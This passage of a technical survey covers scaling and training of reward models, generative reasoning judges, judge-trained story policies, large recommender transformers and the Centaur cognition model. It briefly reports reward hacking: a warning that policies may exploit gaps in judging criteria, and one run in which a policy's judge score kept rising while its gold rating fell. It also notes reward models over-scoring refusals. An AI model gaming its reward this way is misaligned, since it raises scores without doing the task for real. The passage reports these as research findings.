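| Adversarial: spot a planted error, or a fluent answer that is off-topic or incomplete (3 sets) | Fell | Fell | Fell |
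| Objective: prefer the correct answer in code, mathematics, knowledge or instruction following (6 sets) | No gain on any set | Fell slightly on two sets, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
| Subjective: predict the choices of Arena voters, HelpSteer2 raters or GPT-4 (3 sets) | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law in the number of votes at all three model sizes. More votes therefore made the models less likely to favor polished but wrong answers, a common weakness of reward models.

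On the objective tests, whether more votes helped depended on the model's size. With more votes, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on one of the coding sets. Its loss rose, which means it was putting more confidence in wrong answers. It may have learned what a highly rated answer looks like without being able to check whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues call the large model's success emergent, meaning that the ability appears only above a certain size. Because the experiment included just three sizes, it places that threshold somewhere between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and a builder cannot tell from it whether a model with 30 billion would be large enough.

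Results on safety tests, which were not among the 12, were mixed. The loss on harmful requests fell and then leveled off, but the loss on harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game, rose late in training. On a test that combines both kinds, the loss fell for the smallest model, leveled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. A builder who pretrains a large model on votes should check whether it scores refusals too highly.

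Most developers will fine-tune such a model before using it, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model from checkpoints at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. There were already substantial gains at 5 million. After that, accuracy improved most consistently on objective tests. Results on subjective tests fluctuated, but more pretraining gave better results overall.

### Why the tests of taste stayed flat

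Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests favor features that the model gradually stops favoring. The clearest example is length, which the model relied on heavily at first. Its accuracy was 82% on forum pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% on the others. Choosing the longer answer is easy to learn and often works, but to reduce the loss further, the model had to learn features that also explained the exceptions. The correlation between its choices and length fell with more training and was lower in larger models.

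If a test's raters still favor long or heavily formatted answers, a model that relies less on length will lose points with them even as it improves in other ways. To measure this effect, the researchers described each answer by its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature they divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so answers of 300 and 200 tokens differ by 0.2, and then normalized the result. They combined these style differences $Z$ with the difference in the model's scores $D$:

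$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ were chosen to best fit the test's own labels, with $\sigma(R)$ as the predicted probability. The second term accounts for any style preference the raters have, so the model is no longer penalized for lacking it. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the result without style control.

Style control changed the results substantially for Arena voters and GPT-4. The gap between results with and without it widened with larger models and more training votes, as expected from the explanation. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model also did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it did slightly worse. Style therefore accounted for part of the apparent lack of benefit from size.

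Best-of-N sampling gave similar evidence. The models chose among 256 responses to each prompt, and with more training they chose shorter ones. Results judged by Arena Hard, whose instructions favor concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose only criterion is the best answer from a human perspective, the large model did best at 0.6 million. Both judges are language models, so these results don't establish what people would have preferred.

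However, style does not explain everything. There was no trend on HelpSteer2, where trained raters followed detailed guidelines, and controlling for style hardly changed the results. On the other two tests, more votes did not reduce the loss even with style controlled. Overconfidence does not explain the results either, because fitting $\alpha$ rescales the model's scores. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that forum votes conflict with the raters' preferences in other ways.

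These models had not reached the accuracy limit set by noisy labels, which can also flatten a curve because no model can predict votes that are close to random. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the Arena preferences. The same base model reached 65.5% after training on about 800,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, a collection made for training reward models, and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on RLHFlow's comparisons reached 67.6%. Arena votes were therefore more predictable than the StackExchange model's accuracy suggested, and that model needed a more suitable kind of training data.

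A different experiment found a clear benefit from size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, against human preferences in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's preferences and human ones was proportional to size to the power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation, and larger models may also differ in age and training. The result still fits WorldPM's with style controlled, where larger models also came closer to human taste. Adding forum votes did not have the same effect in WorldPM.

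### POLAR's fitted laws

Dou and colleagues fitted explicit formulas for POLAR, their method of pretraining a model to recognize whether two responses came from the same policy. They trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. The validation loss, which is a test loss used during development, followed

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425} \qquad \text{and} \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

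where $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ the amount of computation, used optimally. Both formulas fit the measured points closely, with $R^2$ of about 0.99.

Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 9%, since $10^{-0.0425}$ is 0.907. Ten times as much computation cuts it by about 8%. The first formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, which is twenty times as large. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 65% and 69% for the right answer. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

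The released POLAR models lie outside the range of the fit. The formula predicts a loss of 0.36 at 1.8 billion parameters and 0.34 at 7 billion, but both released models were trained on far more text than the five in the experiment, and the larger is seven times the size of the largest of those five. We also cannot tell from a good fit over a twentyfold range where the curve will level off.

The loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, not how well it agrees with people. The larger released model took almost nine times as many GPU-hours to pretrain as the smaller one, yet it had an advantage only when used to train policies, not in predicting preferences. A builder could not have predicted this from the formula.

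A power law of this form could not continue indefinitely for human judgments. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer one answer, a model that predicts exactly 73% still has a loss of 0.58. The loss can approach zero only on comparisons where all raters agree.

### Ten thousand labels or a million

Suppose two builders want to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. One has 10,000 human comparisons and the other has a million. Assume a label costs $0.50 and a GPU hour costs $3.

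The closest measurements are Wang and colleagues' results from fine-tuning on 7,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The table shows how many points each change added to the average of 18 reward-model tests and to accuracy in predicting Arena voters' preferences. All the figures control for style.

| Change | 18 tests, 7,000 labels | 18 tests, 800,000 labels | Arena, 7,000 labels | Arena, 800,000 labels |
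|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B to 72B, no votes | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Votes added to 7B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Votes added to 72B | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Pretraining on votes helped slightly more than making the model ten times larger when labels were few, but less when there were many. The two datasets also differ in quality and origin, so the table is only a rough guide.

The builder with 10,000 labels should therefore start with a model of about 7 billion parameters and pretrain it on votes. A model of that size would cost about a tenth as much to run as one with 72 billion. Pretraining POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model on 3.6 trillion tokens took about 160,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, WorldPM's 30 billion tokens would take about 1,300 GPU-hours and cost about $4,000. Spending that money on labels instead would buy 8,000 more, nearly doubling the set. The early studies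 suggest this would add about one point, while pretraining on votes added 2.6 points on average.

After that, the next $5,000 should go toward another 10,000 labels for the builder's own task, since one relevant example can be as useful as many general ones. The builder will struggle to detect the improvement, though, because with 2,000 comparisons held out for testing, an accuracy near 70% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

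A larger model is worth its running costs, even with few labels, if it has to recognize correct answers. After pretraining on votes and fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on RM-Bench's coding questions, and the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM-72B scored 69.3%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, they scored 66.5% and 75.0%. Qwen has published WorldPM-72B, so others can use it without paying to pretrain it.

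A builder with a million labels should spend first on model size and use the largest model they can afford to run. WorldPM-72B is worth trying as a starting point because it is already available, but with this many labels it made some scores worse, so the builder should also fine-tune an ordinary base model and compare the two. Model size matters less if the labels are very clean, as Skywork's small models showed.

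Doubling the dataset would now cost $500,000. Even if each doubling still added about one point, as it did early on, that point would cost a hundred times as much as it did for the first builder. The gain might also be smaller, since Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncleaned pairs to their training data without improving on the model they started from. The money would be better spent checking labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions. Judging 100,000 of these pairs again would cost $50,000 and would also show how often people really disagree.

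The answer changes somewhat if the model will be used to train a policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger reward models brought only modest gains in policy training. POLAR's results were more favorable to size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also had more favorable results, with generative judges continuing to improve a policy even when they were larger than the policy. A builder should compare two sizes in short policy training runs, because the two may be almost equally accurate at predicting preferences.

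Either builder can check these estimates before spending more. Shen and colleagues recommend comparing a model trained on the whole dataset with one trained on 10% to 25% of it. The second builder could train models on 100,000, 250,000 and all one million labels, then test each on the same 10,000 held-out comparisons. If the last 750,000 labels added less than a point, another million of the same kind would probably add even less.

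## Letting the model reason before it judges

A generative judge, which gives its verdict as text, can write out its reasoning first. This lets developers use extra computation for each judgment as well as for training.

### From prompt to verdict

The judge's input is one text containing instructions, the prompt and both responses. The template used by Raychev and colleagues asks which of two replies better fulfills an instruction and allows only two outputs, A or B. The judge keeps the language model's original last layer. If $h$ is the final vector and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the layer's weights for the two letters, then, counting only those letters,

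$$P(A) = \frac{e^{w_A \cdot h}}{e^{w_A \cdot h}+e^{w_B \cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_A - w_B)\cdot h\big)$$

A judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first is a classifier that processes its inputs together, except that its classification head starts with weights from the language model.

A judge that reasons first can base its verdict on everything it has written. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge different instructions for two kinds of task. If the prompt involves mathematics, code or specialist knowledge, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For ordinary chat, it lists criteria, gives them weights and justifies them, then compares the responses, quoting from each. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that criteria can also come from people or another model, and warns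 that a policy may exploit gaps in an incomplete list, raising its scores without improving overall quality.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model that writes its own principles, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It can rate one response or several at once. The researchers first tested whether such principles help existing models. On hard chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to the right answer. That filter used the test's own labels, so the last figure shows what better principles might achieve, but a builder couldn't expect to match it. The weaker Gemma 2 27B gained more from its own principles, rising from 59.1% to 64.0%.

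### Turning verdicts into probabilities and scores

The probability a judge assigns to the letter A is a usable forecast when the judge answers immediately, but usually not when it reasons first. By the time it answers, the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, and the final token only repeats it. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reasoned about one response at a time, and 88% of its verdict probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

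The probability that a forecaster needs is an average over all the reasoning $z$ that the judge might have written about the input $s$:

$$P(A \mid s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\pi(A \mid s,z)$$

A builder can estimate the probability that the judge chooses response A by running the judge several times. If the judge chooses A in six of eight runs, the estimate is 75%. Eight runs give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 70%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with eight runs and 8 with 32. The estimate measures the judge's consistency, not the share of people who prefer A, so the builder still needs to check it against human comparisons.

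Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. A common method compares the response with one reference answer and uses the probability that it wins. Because reasoning pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, two responses that both beat the reference get nearly the same score, even if one is much better. RRC counts wins instead, in one of two ways:

- In a tournament, the judge compares every pair of responses the policy has sampled for a prompt. Each response's score is proportional to its number of wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, the algorithm gives priority to those with the largest voting margins and discards any that contradict the resulting order.
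- With anchors, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of answers written in advance by a reference model. The score is proportional to the number of anchors it beats.

Once the tournament has removed all cycles, the win counts for eight responses are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, so neighbors in the ranking are one win apart whether they are almost identical or very different. Comparing responses with anchors preserves more information, because two similar responses tend to beat the same anchors. The anchors also provide a fixed standard as the policy improves.

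The table shows results for a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward models were the same size and learned from the same HelpSteer3 comparisons, but only the judge learned from the raters' written explanations. The win rates are corrected for length.

| Source of the reward | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scalar head | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Judge, verdict probability | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
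| Judge, tournament | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Judge, anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Judge, anchors and eight votes per comparison | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

Extra computation does not explain the whole gain. In a test with smaller judges, where each method used the same number of queries, the tournament had a win rate of 36.4% and anchors 35.8%, compared with 32.8% for verdict probabilities with majority voting.

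The paper presents anchors as requiring less computation than a tournament, but this depends on the number of anchors. A tournament among $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, while comparing them with $n$ anchors takes $mn$. With eight responses and the paper's default of eight anchors, the tournament takes 28 comparisons and the anchor method takes 64. Training with anchors was still faster in the experiment, so the number of comparisons does not reliably predict running time.

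### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

A builder can train a judge that answers at once to imitate correct verdicts by minimizing $-\ln P$ for the right letter on pairs with known winners. A reasoning judge also needs examples of reasoning to imitate, which few datasets contain. The RM-R1 team gave stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, each pair and its winner and had them write a justification. About 8,700 of these examples were enough for the first stage of training.

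The DeepSeek team sampled three judgments of each item from an existing model, kept those that picked the right response, and dropped items that the model always got right. They also sampled judgments with the answer already in the prompt, but some of these skipped the analysis, especially on reasoning problems. Justifications can also be too generic. For the self-trained judge GRAM-R², Wang, Mu and colleagues sampled several justifications and favored those that were much more probable given the pair of responses than without it. A sentence such as "Response A is clearer and more helpful" scores low because it could describe almost any pair.

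Reinforcement learning can train a judge without examples of reasoning to imitate. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns a reward if its verdict is right. Suppose six of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.75, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. Training then makes the six right judgments more likely, with a weight of 0.58 each, and the two wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 1.73 each. If all eight reach the same verdict, their rewards are equal and the pair provides no training signal. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still earns the full reward.

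In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method without human comparisons. They built 22,000 pairs in which one response was worse by design. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had the wrong answer. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses.

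Raychev and colleagues compared training methods on a judge with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-GRM gained much less from reinforcement learning, which raised its average score from 68.8 after imitation to 69.9. Chen, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out their model's full reasoning ability, so they began RM-R1's training with imitation.

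The order of the responses remains a problem for judges that read them together. Before training, J1's 8-billion-parameter base model changed its verdict on 44% of pairs with checkable answers when the order changed. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders helped reduce this to 29%. (A bonus for consistency can also have no effect. Raychev and colleagues added one that multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same amount, and GRPO's rescaling canceled it.)

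Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each response separately from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the right response scored higher. The order of the responses cannot affect this version, but it can give ties. It was right on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%, while the joint version was right in both orders on only 43.9%. If a coin toss settled every tie and every verdict that reversed with the order, both would be right about 58% of the time, so the gap mostly reflects how ties and reversals are counted. Reversals can also be useful, because they identify pairs on which the judge is unreliable.

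### What the extra computation adds

The next table compares judges on two parts of a benchmark, one made of Chatbot Arena votes and the other of questions with checkable answers. The scalar model has the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and was trained on nearly the same preference data.

| Model | Arena votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, without training as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
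| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| J1 70B, 32 votes | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 votes | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 votes with a filter | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Scalar head, 27B | 68.3 | 66.7 |

J1's training added 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 on human votes, which is unsurprising because its training pairs contain planted faults instead of people's choices. Running the judge 32 times added less than a point in each column. DeepSeek-GRM gained more when a second model selected which votes to count. This filter is a 27-billion-parameter scalar model trained to predict whether a judgment is right, so part of the gain comes from the filter's own training. Even with the filter and 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM predicted human votes less well than the scalar model did in a single reading.

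On a benchmark that requires finding the best of several responses, DeepSeek-GRM was right on 57.0% of harmlessness questions, compared with 33.6% for the scalar model. The scalar model scored slightly higher on helpfulness, 64.0% to 62.3%. DeepSeek-GRM has the higher overall average in the paper, 69.9 to 68.6, but that comparison uses a RewardBench score of 81.7 for the scalar model, whose category scores on that benchmark average 87.1. The main table seems to have swapped the scalar model's score with another model's, and correcting this would make the two overall averages almost equal.

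Reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the answer. RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.9 for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, with especially large gains in mathematics and code. The scalar model led on RewardBench, 95.1 to 90.9. GRAM-R², with 8 billion parameters, later beat RM-R1 on RM-Bench. When the DeepSeek team gave their judge the correct answers, its score on checkable questions rose from 59.8 to 91.6. Most of its errors on these questions therefore came from lacking the correct answer, and adding more votes does little to fix such errors.

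The apparent gain from voting also depends on the baseline. DeepSeek-GRM's average score rises from 67.9 with one random sample to 71.0 with 32, a gain of 3.1 points. But a single judgment that uses the most likely token at each step scores 69.9, which reduces the gain to 1.1 points. On RewardBench, 32 votes matched a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter model, but that model had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

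Reasoning takes more computation than a scalar head because a transformer can read a response's tokens in parallel but must write its reasoning one token at a time. J1's joint judges write about 500 tokens per verdict. A scalar model scores eight responses by reading each one once, without writing anything. At 500 tokens per verdict, a tournament comparing every pair of those responses would require 14,000 written tokens, or 112,000 with eight votes per comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that this inefficiency limits the use of such judges in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running the votes in parallel keeps the delay short but does not reduce the computation. In the RRC experiments, the best method took 44% longer than a scalar head, with eight copies of the judge running alongside the policy's training.

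A scalar model trained on human comparisons is therefore the better starting point for forecasting what people will choose. A reasoning judge is worth the extra computation when errors in the responses are hard to spot but possible to check.

### When the more accurate judge trains the weaker policy

Raychev and colleagues tested whether better judging leads to better policies, using short stories, whose quality cannot be checked automatically. They paired Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 of these pairs to answer immediately. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used this gold model in place of human readers for the rest of the experiment.

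The gold model then labeled about 21,800 pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge learned to answer immediately by imitating the labels, and another learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size.

Each judge then trained a policy, which wrote two stories for a prompt. The judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts did not cancel out, online DPO made the preferred story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the policy. The gold model compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows how far the best policy trained by the immediate judge led the best one trained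 by the reasoning judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with immediate answers | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The immediate judges did better in seven of the eight settings, with an average advantage of 126 points across all eight. Five of the intervals exclude zero. These intervals account for uncertainty in the gold model's comparisons but not for variation between training runs, since each setting had only one run per judge. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, losing an average of 130 points by the end, compared with 60 for those trained by immediate judges. One run showed clear overoptimization,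 with the reasoning judge's rating of the policy continuing to rise while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Even among reasoning judges, accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy a judge would produce. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. One possible reason is that accuracy on a fixed set of human stories does not show which mistakes a judge will make on the new stories a policy writes, and some wrong verdicts change the policy more than others. The experiment did not test this explanation. RRC's account of saturated probabilities cannot explain the result, because online DPO uses only the judge's verdicts.

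Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the five best ratings in each run averaged 1467 with the 4-billion-parameter immediate judge, 1513 with the 8-billion one and 1630 with the 14-billion one. The last figure nearly matches the 1645 of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1488 to 1437).

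A higher gold rating does not mean that people would enjoy the stories more. When the policy and the immediate judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best stage began with the same line. The gold model also rates stories without reasoning first and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so its ratings may agree with the immediate judges' in ways that human readers' ratings would not. Because the two kinds of judge had different training methods, the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

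The researchers also had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best stages of four policies. It chose the story from the immediate judge's policy in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, but it suggests that the gold model overstates that policy's advantage. The gold ratings imply win rates above the second model's intervals for both sizes of judge: about 69% against 42.5% (upper limit 58%) with 4-billion-parameter judges, and about 82% against 62.5% (upper limit 76%) with 14-billion-parameter judges.

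## Training on people's recorded choices and actions

Most records of what people prefer are logs of what they did, such as which videos they finished, which links they ignored and what they bought, rather than explicit judgments from raters. A transformer can learn from such a log by predicting each of a person's actions from the sequence of earlier ones, much as a language model learns from a document.

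### Turning a history into a sequence

Suppose a video app shows a woman a cooking video, which she finishes, then a football clip, which she skips, and then a lesson on baking bread, which she likes. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to turn such a history into training data. One is for ranking, where the model scores items the app might show. Items and reactions alternate in the sequence, and the model predicts each reaction from everything before it, including the item itself. The probabilities in this table are invented.

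| Input | Target | Probability given to the target | Penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cooking video | Finished | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Finished | None | | |
| Football clip | Skipped | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Skipped | None | | |
| Bread lesson | Liked | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The penalty for each reaction is $-\ln p$, as in language modeling, and the loss is the average penalty over the three reactions, 0.71. Positions followed by an item have no target, because the app, not the woman, chose the item.

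The other arrangement is for retrieval, which picks candidates from the whole catalog. Each input combines an item with the person's reaction to it, and the target is the next item, provided the person responded well to that one. The cooking video has no target because she skipped the next item. After the football clip, the target is the bread lesson. If the model gives that lesson a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 6.9. A uniform guess over a catalog of a million videos would have a penalty of 13.8, so this is a good prediction for a catalog of that size.

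A recommender usually learns a separate vector for each item from the behavior of the people who encounter it. Two videos can end up with similar vectors because the same people like them, even if their descriptions have nothing in common. This information improves predictions. When Zhai and colleagues gave a model only the items' content, it put the right item among its top 100 candidates 11.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full model.

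### HSTU

Large recommender systems used to depend on thousands of features, many designed by hand, such as a user's past click rate on a topic. The systems' quality leveled off as companies added computation. Zhai and colleagues, at Meta, replaced most of these features with the raw sequence of a user's actions, which they processed with a modified transformer called HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit).

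HSTU's main modification is that its attention weights don't have to add up to 1. In ordinary attention they do, so a user who has watched three baking videos and one who has watched three hundred can produce the same weighted average. HSTU's weights let the number of related items affect the result, which helps when the model has to predict how long someone will watch as well as which item they will prefer.

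Zhai and colleagues compared the designs on 100 billion training examples. An ordinary transformer often failed to train for ranking because its loss exploded. A transformer with the refinements common in recent language models was stable, and its normalized loss on the main engagement measure was only 0.0008 higher than HSTU's, less than the 0.001 difference they consider significant. The complete new system beat the old recommender by 0.0137 on the same measure. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on full action histories, although HSTU ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than the refined transformer.

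The share of cases in which the right item was among the top 100 candidates followed

$$\text{hit rate} = 0.15 + 0.0195 \ln C$$

where $C$ is the training computation per day, in units of $10^{15}$ operations. Ten times the computation adds about 4.5 percentage points. The paper describes this as a power law, but the fitted curve is logarithmic, like the early accuracy curves for comparisons of text.

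The largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly all of which must be in the tables that store a vector for each item or other identifier. The largest network tested had 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which would account for a few hundred million parameters at most.

In a live test, the new ranking model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%. It beat a system that hundreds of people had developed over several years.

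### Recommenders in 2026

At Netflix, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, trained models on 2 trillion behavior tokens and repeat the training regularly as tastes and the catalog change. Their transformers ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the item tables. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right title is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The results for each kind of task fit the formula

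$$P(N) = P_0 - \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $P_0$ is the ceiling that performance approaches as the model grows, and $N_0$ and $a$ come from the fit.

The ceiling was 0.311 for long-term personal taste and 0.604 for short-term engagement. The largest model had almost reached the ceiling for short-term engagement. The fitted ceiling was highest, at 1.075, for behavior driven by timing, new releases or general popularity, which reveals the least about an individual's taste. That estimate is slightly too high, since the maximum possible score is 1, but it suggests that a large enough model could predict such behavior almost perfectly.

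Many recommenders store their predictions and reuse them for hours, by which time the user may already have watched the predicted title. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict several future titles at once, with the loss

$$-\sum_i w_i \ln p(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = r_i\, 2^{-(t_i-t)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the user's history up to time $t$, $y_i$ is a title watched at time $t_i$, and $\beta$ is one hour. A title watched an hour later counts half as much as one watched immediately, and a title watched three hours later counts an eighth as much. When predictions were 48 hours old, training on five future events improved the score by 22% to 28% on all three kinds of task. With fresh predictions, it helped with long-term taste but made the other two worse.

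The researchers ran the 1-billion-parameter system for a week on the traffic of a million users, without showing them its recommendations. It scored 22.5% higher than the 2-million-parameter system on long-term taste, 11.3% higher on short-term engagement and 7.4% higher on behavior driven by timing or popularity. The larger system also had the new loss and could use descriptions of the titles, so size alone does not explain these gains. Its biggest gain, 28.1%, was on titles too new to have vectors of their own, and the descriptions probably explain much of it. Xu and colleagues also report positive results from live tests, but give no figures.

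A live test in *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) isolates the effect of model size better. The recommender's revenue gain rose from 2.13% to 4.43% as the model grew from 30 million to 320 million parameters. Longer user histories can also help. The recommender in *PROMISE* (2026) improved steadily as it received more of each user's history, and the one in *GEMs* (2026) increased watch time in a live test compared with a model that read only the last 256 interactions.

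*LazFormer* (2026) reports a two-week test on a shopping site of a model that used longer histories and had five layers instead of three. Orders rose by 3.38% and the value of sales by 9.85%, so the average order was worth about 6% more. The model handled 12.1% fewer requests per second on the same hardware. A small increase in computation can therefore quickly bring in more money than it costs, though customers who spend more are not necessarily happier with what they bought.

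### Centaur and psychology experiments

Psychology experiments offer a more controlled record of choices, because the experimenter decides and records what each person sees. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) converted 160 experiments into text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical transcript, the participant reads the instructions, picks one of two slot machines, learns how many points it gave and picks again.

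The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts to make a model called Centaur. They left Llama's weights frozen and trained small added matrices, called adapters, with 0.15% as many parameters as Llama. The loss covered only the participants' choices, so Centaur did not learn to predict the instructions or the payouts. Training took about five days on one GPU.

The next table compares its test loss with that of Llama and of cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

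| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The altered tasks vary in difficulty. The new story was a modest change, since it replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same decisions. The three-option task was also a modest change, since Psych-101 includes tasks with two options and with more than three.

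### Does Centaur use the task?

In all these tests, the model's input included the participant's earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model could predict many of them without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could outperform the cognitive models without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when its input left out the earlier choices.

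Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

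The order to output J is weak evidence for this conclusion. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and in the transcripts they pressed other keys despite the order, so an accurate model would ignore it too. Removing the instructions still left the description of each trial and its payout, from which a reader could work out much of the task. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence, but Centaur did significantly worse on it than on the full text in every task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute judged that the study had not refuted the broader research program but had shifted the burden of proof.

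Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing, and the two $L$ terms are the losses with the reduced and full transcripts. Without instructions, $R$ was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "some points", $R$ fell to −0.12. With only the choices left, $R$ was −0.26.

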